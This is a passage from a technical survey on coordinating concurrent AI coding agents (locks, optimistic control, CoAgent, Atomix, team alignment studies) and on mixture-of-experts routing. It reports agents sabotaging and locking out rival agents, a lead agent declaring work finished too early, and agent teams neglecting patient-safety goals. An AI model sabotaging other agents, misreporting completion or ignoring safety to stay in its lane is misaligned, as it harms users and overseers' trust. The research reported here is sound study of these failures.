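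*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two coding agents. Agent A reads a file of shared functions and starts writing a program that calls one of them, f_A. Meanwhile, agent B renames that function to func_A. When A finishes, its program calls a function that no longer exists. This is a stale read, in which an agent acts on information that has changed since the agent read it. The two agents edited different files, so a tool that only looks for overlapping edits would not detect the conflict.

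Two changes can fail to merge even when they edit different files. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, examined 167 pairs of changes with conflicting text. In 79 pairs (47.3%), the two changes had no edited file in common. The branches had started from different versions of the code, so merging them also brought in older differences. The researchers were able to isolate the new edits in 48 of these pairs, and all 48 conflicts then disappeared.

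### Cursor's coordination rules

In January 2026, the chief executive of Cursor, which sells coding tools, announced that a swarm of agents had spent a week building a web browser that "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, which Lin wrote for Cursor, describes the coordination rules the company tried along the way.

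At first, all the agents had equal status and shared a file that listed who was doing what. An agent had to lock the file, claim a task and release the lock. Some agents held the lock too long or never released it, and others changed the file without locking it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

Long lock holds alone can limit a team's output. If each agent holds the lock for 40% of the time it needs for a task, the team can never do more than 1/0.4 = 2.5 agents' worth of work, whether it has five agents or fifty.

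Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control. Agents could read freely, but an agent's write failed if the shared state had changed since that agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust than the lock, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes. They worked for long periods without making progress.

Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, which left no agent responsible for hard problems. The rule may also have contributed, because longer tasks are more likely to fail under it. If there is a 5% chance each minute that another agent changes something relevant, a five-minute change succeeds with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, and a one-hour change with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or 5%.

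The third arrangement gave agents different roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, each worker completed one task without coordinating with the others, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. This solved most of the coordination problems, and the agents wrote more than a million lines of code for the browser.

Lin adds in *Towards self-driving codebases* that several later additions failed. An agent that checked and merged everyone's work became a bottleneck, so Cursor removed it. A single lead agent that had to plan, supervise, edit and merge sometimes stopped working or declared the project finished too early. In the final design, planners hand parts of the project to subplanners, and each worker uses its own copy of the repository.

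Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. Under that requirement, one typo could halt the whole team, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and overwrote each other's repairs. With a small, steady error rate, the team made about 1,000 changes an hour at its peak, but someone has to clean up a copy of the code before release.

### The same task under an old and a new system

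In a later experiment, Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compared this system with a redesigned one. Both had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its manual, using the same models and the same time limit. These are the results with the model Grok 4.5:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Paused before 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
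| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

The old system made changes about 70 times as fast, but much of this work was wasted. Planners that had no information about each other built the same component more than once, and the code ended up with three SQL packages. When two workers' changes conflicted, a worker usually overwrote the other's change or abandoned its own. The new system has a neutral agent arbitrate each conflict, and planners record their decisions in shared documents.

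Agents had also avoided changing core code even when it needed changing. The new system lets an agent break other parts of the program on purpose if it leaves a comment explaining why. Agents whose code no longer compiles then find the comment and adapt their own work. The new rule, like the earlier move to planners, changed which tasks the agents would attempt.

All of this is the vendor Cursor's own account. During the browser project, Cursor changed its models and prompts along with its coordination rules, and it ran no controlled comparison of locks, optimistic control and planners. The SQLite test is better evidence because the models and time limit stayed the same. The new system scored higher with all four model combinations, but it differed from the old one in many ways, so the test doesn't show how much the neutral arbiter contributed.

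### Locks that worked

Carlini had more success with locks in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen agents based on Anthropic's model Claude shared a repository without a planner. An agent locked a task by adding a small file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system Git made the second one choose another. The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that could build the Linux operating system.

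Each of these agents needed a lock only for its own task, whereas Cursor's agents all had to lock the same file. An agent that ignored the lock would have duplicated some work but not stopped the others. Agents worked on their own copies of the code and merged their changes when they finished.

The locks stopped helping when the agents tried to compile Linux, because that was one large task. All sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with an established compiler and only a random selection of files with the new one, so that different agents ran into different bugs.

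According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), early attempts to have agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents duplicated work and lost track of which results depended on which. The agents succeeded with a platform that kept a shared map of these dependencies.

### Serializability and two ways to enforce it

Database designers dealt with such conflicts decades ago. They group the reads and writes that belong to one job into a transaction. A run of several transactions is serializable if its outcome matches what they would have produced by running one at a time in at least one order.

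*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to LLM agents and treats each agent's whole task as one transaction. Each agent must see what it would have seen at its place in the order, and every file or setting must end up as that order would have left it.

Under two-phase locking, a process takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it writes. Other processes can read an item that has a shared lock but cannot change it. In the version that Lyu and colleagues use, the process keeps all its locks until it finishes.

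Under full optimistic control, a process takes no locks. It writes to a private copy and keeps a list of what it has read. When it finishes, the system checks whether another process has changed anything on the list. If not, the system publishes the writes. Otherwise, it discards them and the process starts again.

Locking and optimistic control both suit short transactions that read little. LLM agents often search a whole repository before they start, so they would have to lock most of it or check a long list of reads for conflicts. Optimistic control also needs somewhere to keep unpublished writes. A live cluster has no private copy for this, so a command has to take effect before the agent can see whether it worked.

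### Two correct agents and a faulty release

Lyu and colleagues recorded a failure on a cluster running Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers. A faulty update had left three services, including one called geo, running a bad image (a packaged version of a program). Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary release of geo, a second copy that would later receive a small share of real traffic. The copy had to use the same image as geo.

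1. A listed the services and found three with the bad image.
2. B read geo's image, which was still the bad one.
3. B created the canary with that image.
4. A repaired the three services on its list, which did not include the canary.

Both agents reported success. A's final check showed the canary, but A decided it was outside its task. The canary was not yet running, so nothing would have raised an alarm until the release sent real users to it.

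If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had gone first, A would have found and repaired four services. The canary would have gotten the good image in either order, so the actual run was not serializable. A read the list before B added to it, so A must come first. But B read geo's image before A changed it, so B must come first too, and no order satisfies both. Giving the agents separate areas of responsibility would not have helped, because A already changed only existing services and B only created a new one.

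The researchers ran the same two tasks under different rules:

| Rule | Seconds | Canary's image |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 | Good |
| No control | 31.8 | Bad |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 | Good |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 | Good |
| CoAgent | 32.8 | Good |

Under two-phase locking, the agents deadlocked. A could not change geo because B held a read lock on it, and B could not add a service because A held a read lock on the list. The system stopped B, undid its work and restarted it. Under optimistic control, B finished but lost about 32 seconds of work because A had changed services that B had read. CoAgent notified B that geo's image had changed, and B corrected the one setting that depended on it.

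### How notify-and-repair works

CoAgent relies on an LLM agent's ability to judge whether a change matters to its plan, which an ordinary database transaction cannot do. Before the agents start, CoAgent puts them in a fixed order that determines which agent has to take the other's changes into account. The order does not reflect the importance of their tasks.

- When an agent reads something, it sees the changes of agents before it in the order but not those of agents after it.
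- Writes take effect at once, and each comes with a way to undo it. If an earlier agent's write arrives late, CoAgent undoes the later agents' writes where necessary and reapplies them in the right order.
- If an earlier agent changes something that a later one has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent, which decides whether to repair its work.

Notifications go in only one direction because two-way notifications might never end. Suppose x and y are both 8. Agent 1 has to set x to half of y, and agent 2 has to set y to half of x. If both read the starting values, both write 4. With two-way notifications, each agent then learns that the other's value has changed and halves its own again, forever. With one-way notifications, only agent 2 learns of a change. It sets y to 2 and stops, which leaves x = 4 and y = 2, as if agent 1 had gone first.

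Some actions, such as sending an email, have no undo. CoAgent holds these back until every earlier agent has finished.

Lyu and colleagues prove that the result is serializable under three assumptions:

- Each agent would succeed if it worked alone.
- Agents act only through tools that declare what they read and change, and they deal with each notification before acting again.
- A notified agent correctly judges whether the change matters, and it repairs exactly the work that depended on the old value.

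The second assumption rules out unrestricted use of the command line, because a single command can change almost anything. CoAgent therefore has a separate agent that builds suitable tools on request and may inspect the cluster but not change it. The third assumption makes correctness depend on a language model's judgement, whereas a lock works without the process using it having to interpret the conflict.

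### Results on ten pairs of tasks

The researchers tested the rules on ten pairs of office and cluster tasks, running ten trials per pair with the inexpensive model DeepSeek v4 flash.

| Rule | Speed | Tokens used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 1.00 | 1.00 | Reference |
| No control | About 1.5 | About 1 | 13% of trials passed |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | Above 1 | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
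| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | About 5% less often correct than the reference |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the cost of running the model rises with the number of tokens. Running two agents at once could at best double the speed, but locking eliminated almost all of that gain. Optimistic control was slower than running the agents one after the other, because an agent that failed the final check had to repeat minutes of work.

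CoAgent's errors occurred when its third assumption failed. In five of the 100 trials, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer such errors.

The researchers chose every pair because its tasks would conflict, so the 13% does not measure how often uncontrolled agents fail in ordinary use. Each trial also had only two agents. With dozens, a change by an early agent could trigger repairs by many later ones, and the tests did not measure how much work those repairs would take.

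### Knowing what an agent relied on

Optimistic control requires a record of what each agent has read. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a system that infers this from the agents' web requests, so the agents don't have to declare anything. In tests that produced 427,308 conflicts, the system let no agent overwrite a version it had not seen. But on the main workload, it could observe only 26.1% of what the agents drew on at each step. Agents can also use what they remember from earlier steps, which a request log for the current step does not show.

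S-Bus worked as intended when each agent wrote its own document and only read the others. When several agents wrote one shared text, a language-model judge found contradictions in 100% of the texts produced with S-Bus, compared with 85.6% when later writes replaced earlier ones. S-Bus had preserved every agent's contribution, including those that conflicted. This is a form of fusion, and its result can be worse than letting one process control the output.

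A check can also be too strict. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compares three conditions that a system could check before it accepts a write. It could require that nothing has changed, that nothing the agent read has changed, or that a particular fact the action depends on still holds. Suppose an agent reads a settings file and edits a program to match one setting, but another agent adds a comment to the file before the system accepts the edit. Under the first two conditions, the system would reject the edit even though the setting is the same. Under the third, it would accept the edit, but somebody has to identify the right fact in advance.

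### When an action becomes permanent

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) is about when a tool's effects should become final. In most agent software, they become final as soon as the tool returns a result, so they remain even if a later step fails.

In one Atomix example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them later, possibly for a fee. It holds the email in a queue and reports this to the agent. When all the steps have finished, the software that coordinates the agents closes the list of things the booking has read or changed. Atomix sends the email only when no earlier job can still affect anything on that list. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and deletes the email.

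The researchers tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because a later step had failed. Atomix sent none. A system without such control sent all 500, and one that tried to undo actions sent 400. Two other methods also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email, Atomix sent 300, so its protection depends on correct labels.

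They also had four agents make conflicting changes to the same customer orders. With a lock around each tool call, there were 4.91 harmful conflicts per run, almost as many as the 4.97 without any control. An agent released the lock after reading an order and took it again only to write, so another agent could change the order while the first was planning. A lock on the whole job prevented all the conflicts but made agents wait, even when they were working on different orders. Atomix also prevented the conflicts, without measurable waiting.

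### Better rules or better models

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures blamed on poor communication between agents are really conflicts over shared data. They cite CAID, a system in which each coding agent works on its own copy of the workspace and the changes are checked when the copies are merged. CAID scored 63.3%, compared with 57.2% for a single agent and 55.5% for agents sharing one workspace.

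Their other evidence is less direct. In an earlier survey, misalignment between agents accounted for 36.9% of failures, and they attribute this category to stale reads and inconsistent data. But misalignment can also occur when an agent ignores a message that is correct and up to date, which no lock would prevent.

They also argue that better models will still need explicit control, because the chance of a conflict approaches certainty as a team grows. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the choice of model made a large difference. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a fantasy game in a shared repository. Agents based on the older models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files and then abandoned most of their conflicting changes. Agents based on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their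 changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work. The games were poor with every model.

Anthropic also told some teams to divide into roles or to take orders from a chief executive, but this made little difference. Cursor's roles may have helped more because its software enforced them. A Cursor worker received one task and had no contact with other workers, while Anthropic's agents could all read and write on a shared forum.

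In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents each had orders to rewrite the same server program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With no rule to settle the conflict, the agents sabotaged each other's work. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, some when the others gave up, and some in a truce. With the model Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the two oldest models ended by force or never settled.

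### Diffusion of responsibility

A team of agents can avoid every conflict over its files and still neglect a goal that is not part of any agent's task. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams achieved business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically or safely. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

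In their main test, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. To meet the safety goal, the program had to treat at least 27 of them, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if it treated nobody else. Within the budget, it could treat only 14 patients, or half of the sepsis cases at best, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

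Either a single agent built the whole program, or a manager divided the work among eight coders who shared a workspace but could not message each other. The share of cases the program caught was lower for the team than for the single agent by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 points with Opus 4.7, and only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's behaviour on its own is therefore a poor predictor of how a team of its copies will behave.

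Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix this once they had discovered it. Agents often kept to their assigned part even when they saw a problem that a single agent would have fixed.

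The researchers then compared other arrangements' gains over the ordinary team before and after accounting for differences in testing, discovery and attempted fixes. The gains are in percentage points of sepsis cases caught, across all five models.

| Arrangement | Gain | Gain after accounting for these behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
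| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, was responsible for the safety of the whole program, and could change any file. Most of the lead's benefit disappears once the comparison accounts for the three behaviours, which suggests that the lead helped by getting the team to test and repair the complete program. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, probably made each coder more cautious but did not increase testing.

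The language model that identified these behaviours in the transcripts knew how each program had scored. It had to support its findings with quotations, but knowing the scores could still have made the link between the behaviours and the scores look stronger than it was. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The evidence that naming a lead helps does not depend on this analysis, because the researchers assigned the lead themselves and measured the finished program.

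Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work. The lead alone worked better with some models than with others, and the lead and document together were the most reliable. All the models were versions of Claude, so other models may respond differently.

In the ordinary team, often no agent tried to change the code to make the whole program safer, which is a different problem from starvation. Naming a lead created a process with that goal and gave it access to every file.

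Cursor's design has a similar weakness. Each worker focuses on one task and has no information about the rest of the project, which helps workers run in parallel but makes them unlikely to notice a fault in the whole. Planners oversee the whole project, but they write no code and rely partly on workers' reports. The SQLite test measured whether the database gave correct answers, so the agents could have neglected, without lowering the score, a goal that neither the instructions nor the planners mentioned.

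## Routing between experts inside a language model

Each agent in such a team runs on a language model, and many of these models contain their own arbitration rule. A mixture-of-experts layer has many small neural networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. Training adjusts the experts and the router together to make the whole model better at predicting text, so the experts do not have separate goals, unlike the processes in Humphrys's house. They still compete for tokens to process, and therefore for training.

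### How an expert layer works

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers that each add an update to the list. In an ordinary layer, the same feed-forward network calculates part of this update for every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with dozens or hundreds of networks called experts. A router multiplies the hidden state by a table of learned numbers to score each expert. The k experts with the highest scores run, and the layer takes a weighted sum of their outputs.

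In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) calculated the weights from the scores of the chosen experts only. An expert with score s gets a weight proportional to e^s, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose four experts have scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and k is 2. The model runs only the first two experts for this token and combines their outputs, with weights of 7.39/10.11 = 0.73 and 2.72/10.11 = 0.27.

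The experts in each layer compete for a share of the computation and of that layer's update, and the model chooses the next word only after the last layer. The test model in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) has 48 expert layers, each with 256 competing experts. Six of them run per token in each layer, so one token goes through 48 rounds of routing and 288 runs of these experts. Each layer also has a shared expert that processes every token without competing.

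This design lets a model store much more than it uses for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 40 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. In tests by Shazeer and colleagues, a model with 4,096 experts had a perplexity 24% lower than models that did the same amount of computation without choosing among experts.

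### Router collapse

Router collapse can begin when one expert starts with slightly higher scores by chance. That expert processes more tokens, so it improves faster, and the router learns to score it higher still. The neglected experts keep performing poorly because they get little training, and the router rarely gets evidence that they could do better. *Conditional computation in neural networks* (2024) calls this "expert starvation". Holland's bucket brigade had a similar feedback loop, because rules that had won money could make higher bids.

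Shazeer and colleagues measured how much uneven routing harmed a model with 256 experts, four of which ran per token. Equal routing would have sent each expert about 1.6% of the tokens. Without balancing, the busiest expert received 17.8 times that share, or about 28%, and the model's perplexity was 39.8. Balancing lowered the perplexity to 35.6. A balanced model with only 32 experts reached 39.7, so uneven routing had cancelled out the benefit of the other 224 experts.

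Uneven loads also waste hardware. Large models spread their experts over many processors, which all have to wait for the busiest one before the next layer can start.

### Penalties for uneven use

Shazeer and colleagues discouraged collapse by adding a two-part penalty to the error that training minimises. One part grows when some experts have a larger total weight than others, and the other grows when some process more tokens. Even weights do not ensure even loads, because one expert may process a few tokens with large weights while another processes many with small weights. The busiest expert had 1.47 times the average load with only the penalty on weights, 1.15 times with only the penalty on token numbers, and 1.14 times with both. Once the loads were roughly even, making them more even helped the hardware but did not improve predictions, with perplexity at 35.6 or 35.7 in all three cases.

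Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) simplified the rule in *Switch Transformers* by running only one expert per token. Under the earlier formula, a single chosen expert would always have a weight of 1, so the router could not learn from the result. They therefore calculated the weights over all the experts before choosing one. In the four-expert example, the first expert then has a weight of 0.61. If a larger weight would improve the prediction, training raises that expert's score.

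Their penalty is

α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N),

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that expert i processes, and Pᵢ is its average weight before the choice. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. With perfect balance among four experts, every f and P is 1/4 and the penalty is α. If every token had the scores in the example, the first expert would process them all, and the penalty would be α × 4 × 0.61 = 2.44α. Training can reduce it by lowering the scores of the busy expert.

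The penalty encourages balance but does not guarantee it, so Fedus and colleagues also limited how many tokens each expert could take. With 1,600 tokens, four experts and 25% spare room, each expert can take at most 500. Any further tokens sent to a full expert skip the experts in that layer and continue unchanged. This usually happened to fewer than 1% of tokens.

In a comparison on identical hardware, the best model with one expert per token reached a set level of quality in 62.8 hours. The best model with two experts per token took 68.7 hours, and a larger model without experts took 131.1 hours.

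If the penalty's strength, α, is too small, the router sends most tokens to a few experts. If it is too large, the router sends tokens to unsuitable experts to balance the load, and the model predicts text less well.

### Equal shares by auction

*BASE Layers* (Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) makes balance a requirement instead of a goal, so every expert must process the same number of tokens during training. An algorithm looks for the assignment of tokens to experts with the highest total score that meets this requirement.

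Suppose two experts have to take one token each, and the scores are:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 5 | 4 |
| Expert B | 4 | 1 |

If each token went to its highest-scoring expert, A would get both. Giving token 1 to A and token 2 to B satisfies the condition with a total score of 6, but giving token 1 to B and token 2 to A also satisfies it and raises the total to 8.

The algorithm finds the better assignment through an auction in which experts bid for tokens. Each expert bids the difference between its highest token score and its second highest. For token 1, A bids 5 − 4 = 1 and B bids 4 − 1 = 3, so B wins and the price of token 1 rises to 3. Token 1 is now worth 5 − 3 = 2 to A, so A takes token 2, which is worth 4. As in W-learning, the winner is the bidder that would lose the most by missing out. The prices exist only during the calculation, so no expert can build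 up wealth or run out of it.

The BASE model processed 545,000 tokens a second in training, compared with 469,000 for a Switch model and 292,000 for a model with two experts per token. Much of this advantage came from having only one expert layer, while the others had one in every second layer. With two expert layers, BASE processed 475,000 tokens a second. BASE predicted text about as well as the model with two experts per token and better than Switch.

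The auction cannot run when the model generates text, because the right assignment depends on tokens that do not exist yet. Instead, each token goes to its highest-scoring expert, which makes the experts' loads somewhat uneven.

*Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (2021) casts doubt on how much the auction contributes. It replaced the auction in the BASE model with a fixed formula that assigns tokens to experts in advance, and changed nothing else. The resulting model predicted text better throughout training and trained about 11% faster. The BASE model became mildly unstable late in training, presumably because tokens kept moving between experts. A stable assignment may therefore matter more than a well-matched one, at least when each token goes to a single expert.

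### Experts that pick tokens

In *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing*, Zhou, Lei and colleagues had experts select tokens instead of tokens selecting experts. Each expert takes a fixed number of tokens, those that score highest for it. With eight tokens, four experts and an average of two experts per token, each expert takes four tokens. Every expert has the same load, but a token may get all four experts or none, so the model can use more computation on some tokens than on others.

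This model needed less than half as many training steps to reach the same perplexity as a model in which each token picked two experts. Each of the other model's steps also took 20% longer, because the processors had to wait for the busiest expert. After further training on eleven language tasks, the largest version of this model averaged 92.6, compared with 90.3 for two experts per token and 88.9 for Switch.

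The drawback is that later tokens affect how earlier ones are routed. If an expert has one place left, an early token gets it only if no later token scores higher. If the early token misses out, that reveals something about the later text, which the model is supposed to predict. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated that the routing choices in a model with nine expert layers, 16 experts per layer and an average of two experts per token could carry more than 50 bits per token, which is enough to identify the next token.

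They also found signs that a model used this information. When experts chose from groups of 512 tokens instead of 8,192, the training error fell by about 10%, an abnormally large drop. Shuffling the tokens before forming the groups largely removed the effect. The leak may be small when experts choose from very large groups, but the rule still does not work as designed in a model that writes one token at a time.

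### A bias that changes only the choice

Wang, Gao and colleagues, working at the Chinese company DeepSeek, proposed a rule that balances the experts without a penalty or future tokens. Each expert has a bias, which the router adds to its score when it chooses the experts but leaves out when it calculates the weights. In the example with four experts, a bias of 0.6 on the third has this effect:

| Expert | Score | Bias | Score used for the choice | Weight |
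|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | – |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.18 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | – |

The third expert displaces the second, but its weight comes from its original score of 0.5. If the bias also counted towards the weight, the third expert would have 0.29 instead of 0.18. The rule thus gives a neglected expert tokens to learn from while limiting its effect on the output. (DeepSeek's own models convert each score into a number between 0 and 1 before adding the bias, but the principle is the same.)

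After each batch of training text, the system lowers the bias of every expert that received more tokens than average and raises the bias of the others by the same small amount. The bias of an unused expert therefore keeps rising until the router chooses that expert, much as an urge that is not acted on keeps building in Lorenz's tank. The adjustment uses only earlier batches, so it does not give the model information about future tokens.

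In a model with three billion parameters, the busiest expert had on average 4% more than an equal share under this rule, compared with 52% more under a penalty. Perplexity was also slightly better, at 7.92 instead of 7.97.

When the biases changed in steps of 0.0001, they adapted too slowly at the start of training, and with steps of 0.01 they fluctuated too much towards the end. A step of 0.001 worked best in models with 64 competing experts, but *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) found that the same step could make models with 512 or more experts worse.

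A possible reason is that the biases never settle when the step size is fixed. A bias moves by the full step even if the expert has only one token too many, and with more experts these movements add up to a larger disturbance. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes unstable routing in early training runs of Trinity Large. As one of several remedies, the developers shrank the steps as the loads approached balance. Wang, Gao and colleagues had tried steps proportional to the imbalance and found slightly better balance but no better predictions, so the change may matter only in larger models.

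### Balance over which text?

Every balancing rule has to define the set of tokens over which the loads should be even. Suppose a layer has four experts, and the training text is half code and half prose. If the loads must be even within each document, every expert has to process a quarter of the code and a quarter of the prose. If they only have to be even over the whole mixture, two experts can process all the code and the other two all the prose.

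Many training programs used to calculate the penalty separately on each processor, over only a few documents at a time. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, calculated it over much larger sets instead. These are some of their results:

| Model and rule | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion parameters, penalty | 4 | 8.167 |
| 3.4 billion parameters, penalty | 512 | 8.038 |
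| 3.4 billion parameters, bias | 4 | 8.521 |
| 3.4 billion parameters, bias | 512 | 8.080 |
| 15 billion parameters, penalty | 16 | 5.778 |
| 15 billion parameters, penalty | 512 | 5.603 |

The larger model's score on a set of school maths problems rose from 48.1% to 54.3%. The experts also specialised much more clearly by topic. No expert processed more than 15% of the tokens in code or maths with small sets, but many processed over 20% of the tokens in maths with large sets.

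A larger set contains both more tokens and more varied ones. To separate these effects, Qiu and colleagues balanced the loads over small random samples from the whole mixture. Perplexity was 8.041, almost as good as with the full set, so variety accounts for nearly all the gain.

These results also weaken the case that a bias is better than a penalty. When both rules balanced 512 sequences together, the penalty did slightly better. Wang, Gao and colleagues defined their penalty over single sequences but adjusted the bias over whole batches, so part of the bias's advantage may have come from balancing over more sequences. However, Qiu and colleagues work mainly in the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, and each team may have tuned its preferred method better.

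Specialisation can still make the hardware less efficient. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), the model may need uneven specialisation, but the hardware works best with even loads. In *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), balancing the loads over the text as a whole gave the experts sharper preferences for particular topics but made the loads mildly uneven.

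### Which rules open-weight models use

Some models with public weights use the penalty, and others use the bias. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 uses a penalty over the whole training batch, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL use a bias. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also uses a penalty.

In Trinity Large, the clearest example from 2026, the router uses the bias to choose experts and the original scores to weight their outputs, as in DeepSeek's design, with the modified steps described above. Recent research models follow the same design. The model in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) has no limit on how many tokens an expert can take, so every token reaches its chosen experts.

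These examples do not show which balancing rule the strongest open-weight models of late 2026 use. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes one such model, 375B-A23B, which has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them, about 6%, for each token. The model ranks first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and agentic work.

### What the experts specialise in

Much of the specialisation among experts is more superficial than knowledge of a subject such as law or chemistry. Lewis and colleagues looked at which words most often led to each expert in their BASE model. One expert mostly handled numbers, another possessives such as "his" and "their", and a third forms of the verb "to be". Other researchers have found experts that mainly handle one language, and have used them to improve models in languages with little training text.

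*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) explains these patterns by how the router works. The router scores experts only by multiplying a token's hidden state by fixed numbers, so tokens with similar hidden states get similar expert scores. If a model represents two pieces of code similarly, it will use similar experts for both. The specialisation therefore comes from how the model represents text.

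A hidden state also depends on the surrounding text, so the same word can go to different experts in different contexts. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" activated many of the same experts in everyday text as in code in the first layer, but the overlap was smaller in later layers.

Balancing may affect what the router responds to. In the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b, the hidden states of different tokens become more alike, which would otherwise send them to the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that the router largely ignores what the tokens have in common, and they prove that a balancing penalty has this effect in a simplified model. They did not find the effect in two models that use a bias instead. But in one of these, Trinity Mini, the hidden states did not become more alike, so the difference may not be due to the balancing rule.

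### A standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that a few experts receive much of the routing weight on every topic. They gave three models multiple-choice questions from nine fields, including maths, law and medicine. In the layers they describe in detail, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received between 30% and 70% of the routing weight across the fields. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 competing experts received 70.5%, compared with the 6.25% they would have received if the weight had been shared equally.

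This can be consistent with the even loads that balancing is meant to produce, because the two measurements cover different tokens. Balancing applies to all the tokens in the training text, but Wang, Xu and colleagues normally measured routing only at the last token of each question, which probably plays much the same role whatever the subject. An expert could dominate at that token and still have an equal share overall. The committee's members also tended to handle question marks and words such as "which", "suppose" and "the", which fits the superficial specialisation in the BASE model.

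The researchers then blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and let the remaining experts take over its weight.

| Blocked layer | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

The model clearly depended on these experts. With them blocked, it scored well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. Losing its knowledge of the subjects would not explain a score that low, so the blocking probably disrupted its ability to answer in general. The researchers did not systematically compare this with blocking other experts that run equally often, which might have done similar damage.

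The committee's membership also changed with the number of experts run per token. The model OLMoE normally runs eight. When the researchers reduced this to six, only 39% of the original committee's members remained, and when they reduced it to four, only 17% did. More than half of the members also changed when they raised the number to 12 or 16.

Routing can change when a model starts writing its answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that prompts on unrelated subjects sometimes activated almost the same experts in the deeper layers, but that the model used different experts for each once it began to answer. Experts that had hardly run while the model read the prompt still mattered for what it wrote. An engineer who removed these experts to save memory, after checking only which ones ran on the prompts, could therefore make the answers worse.

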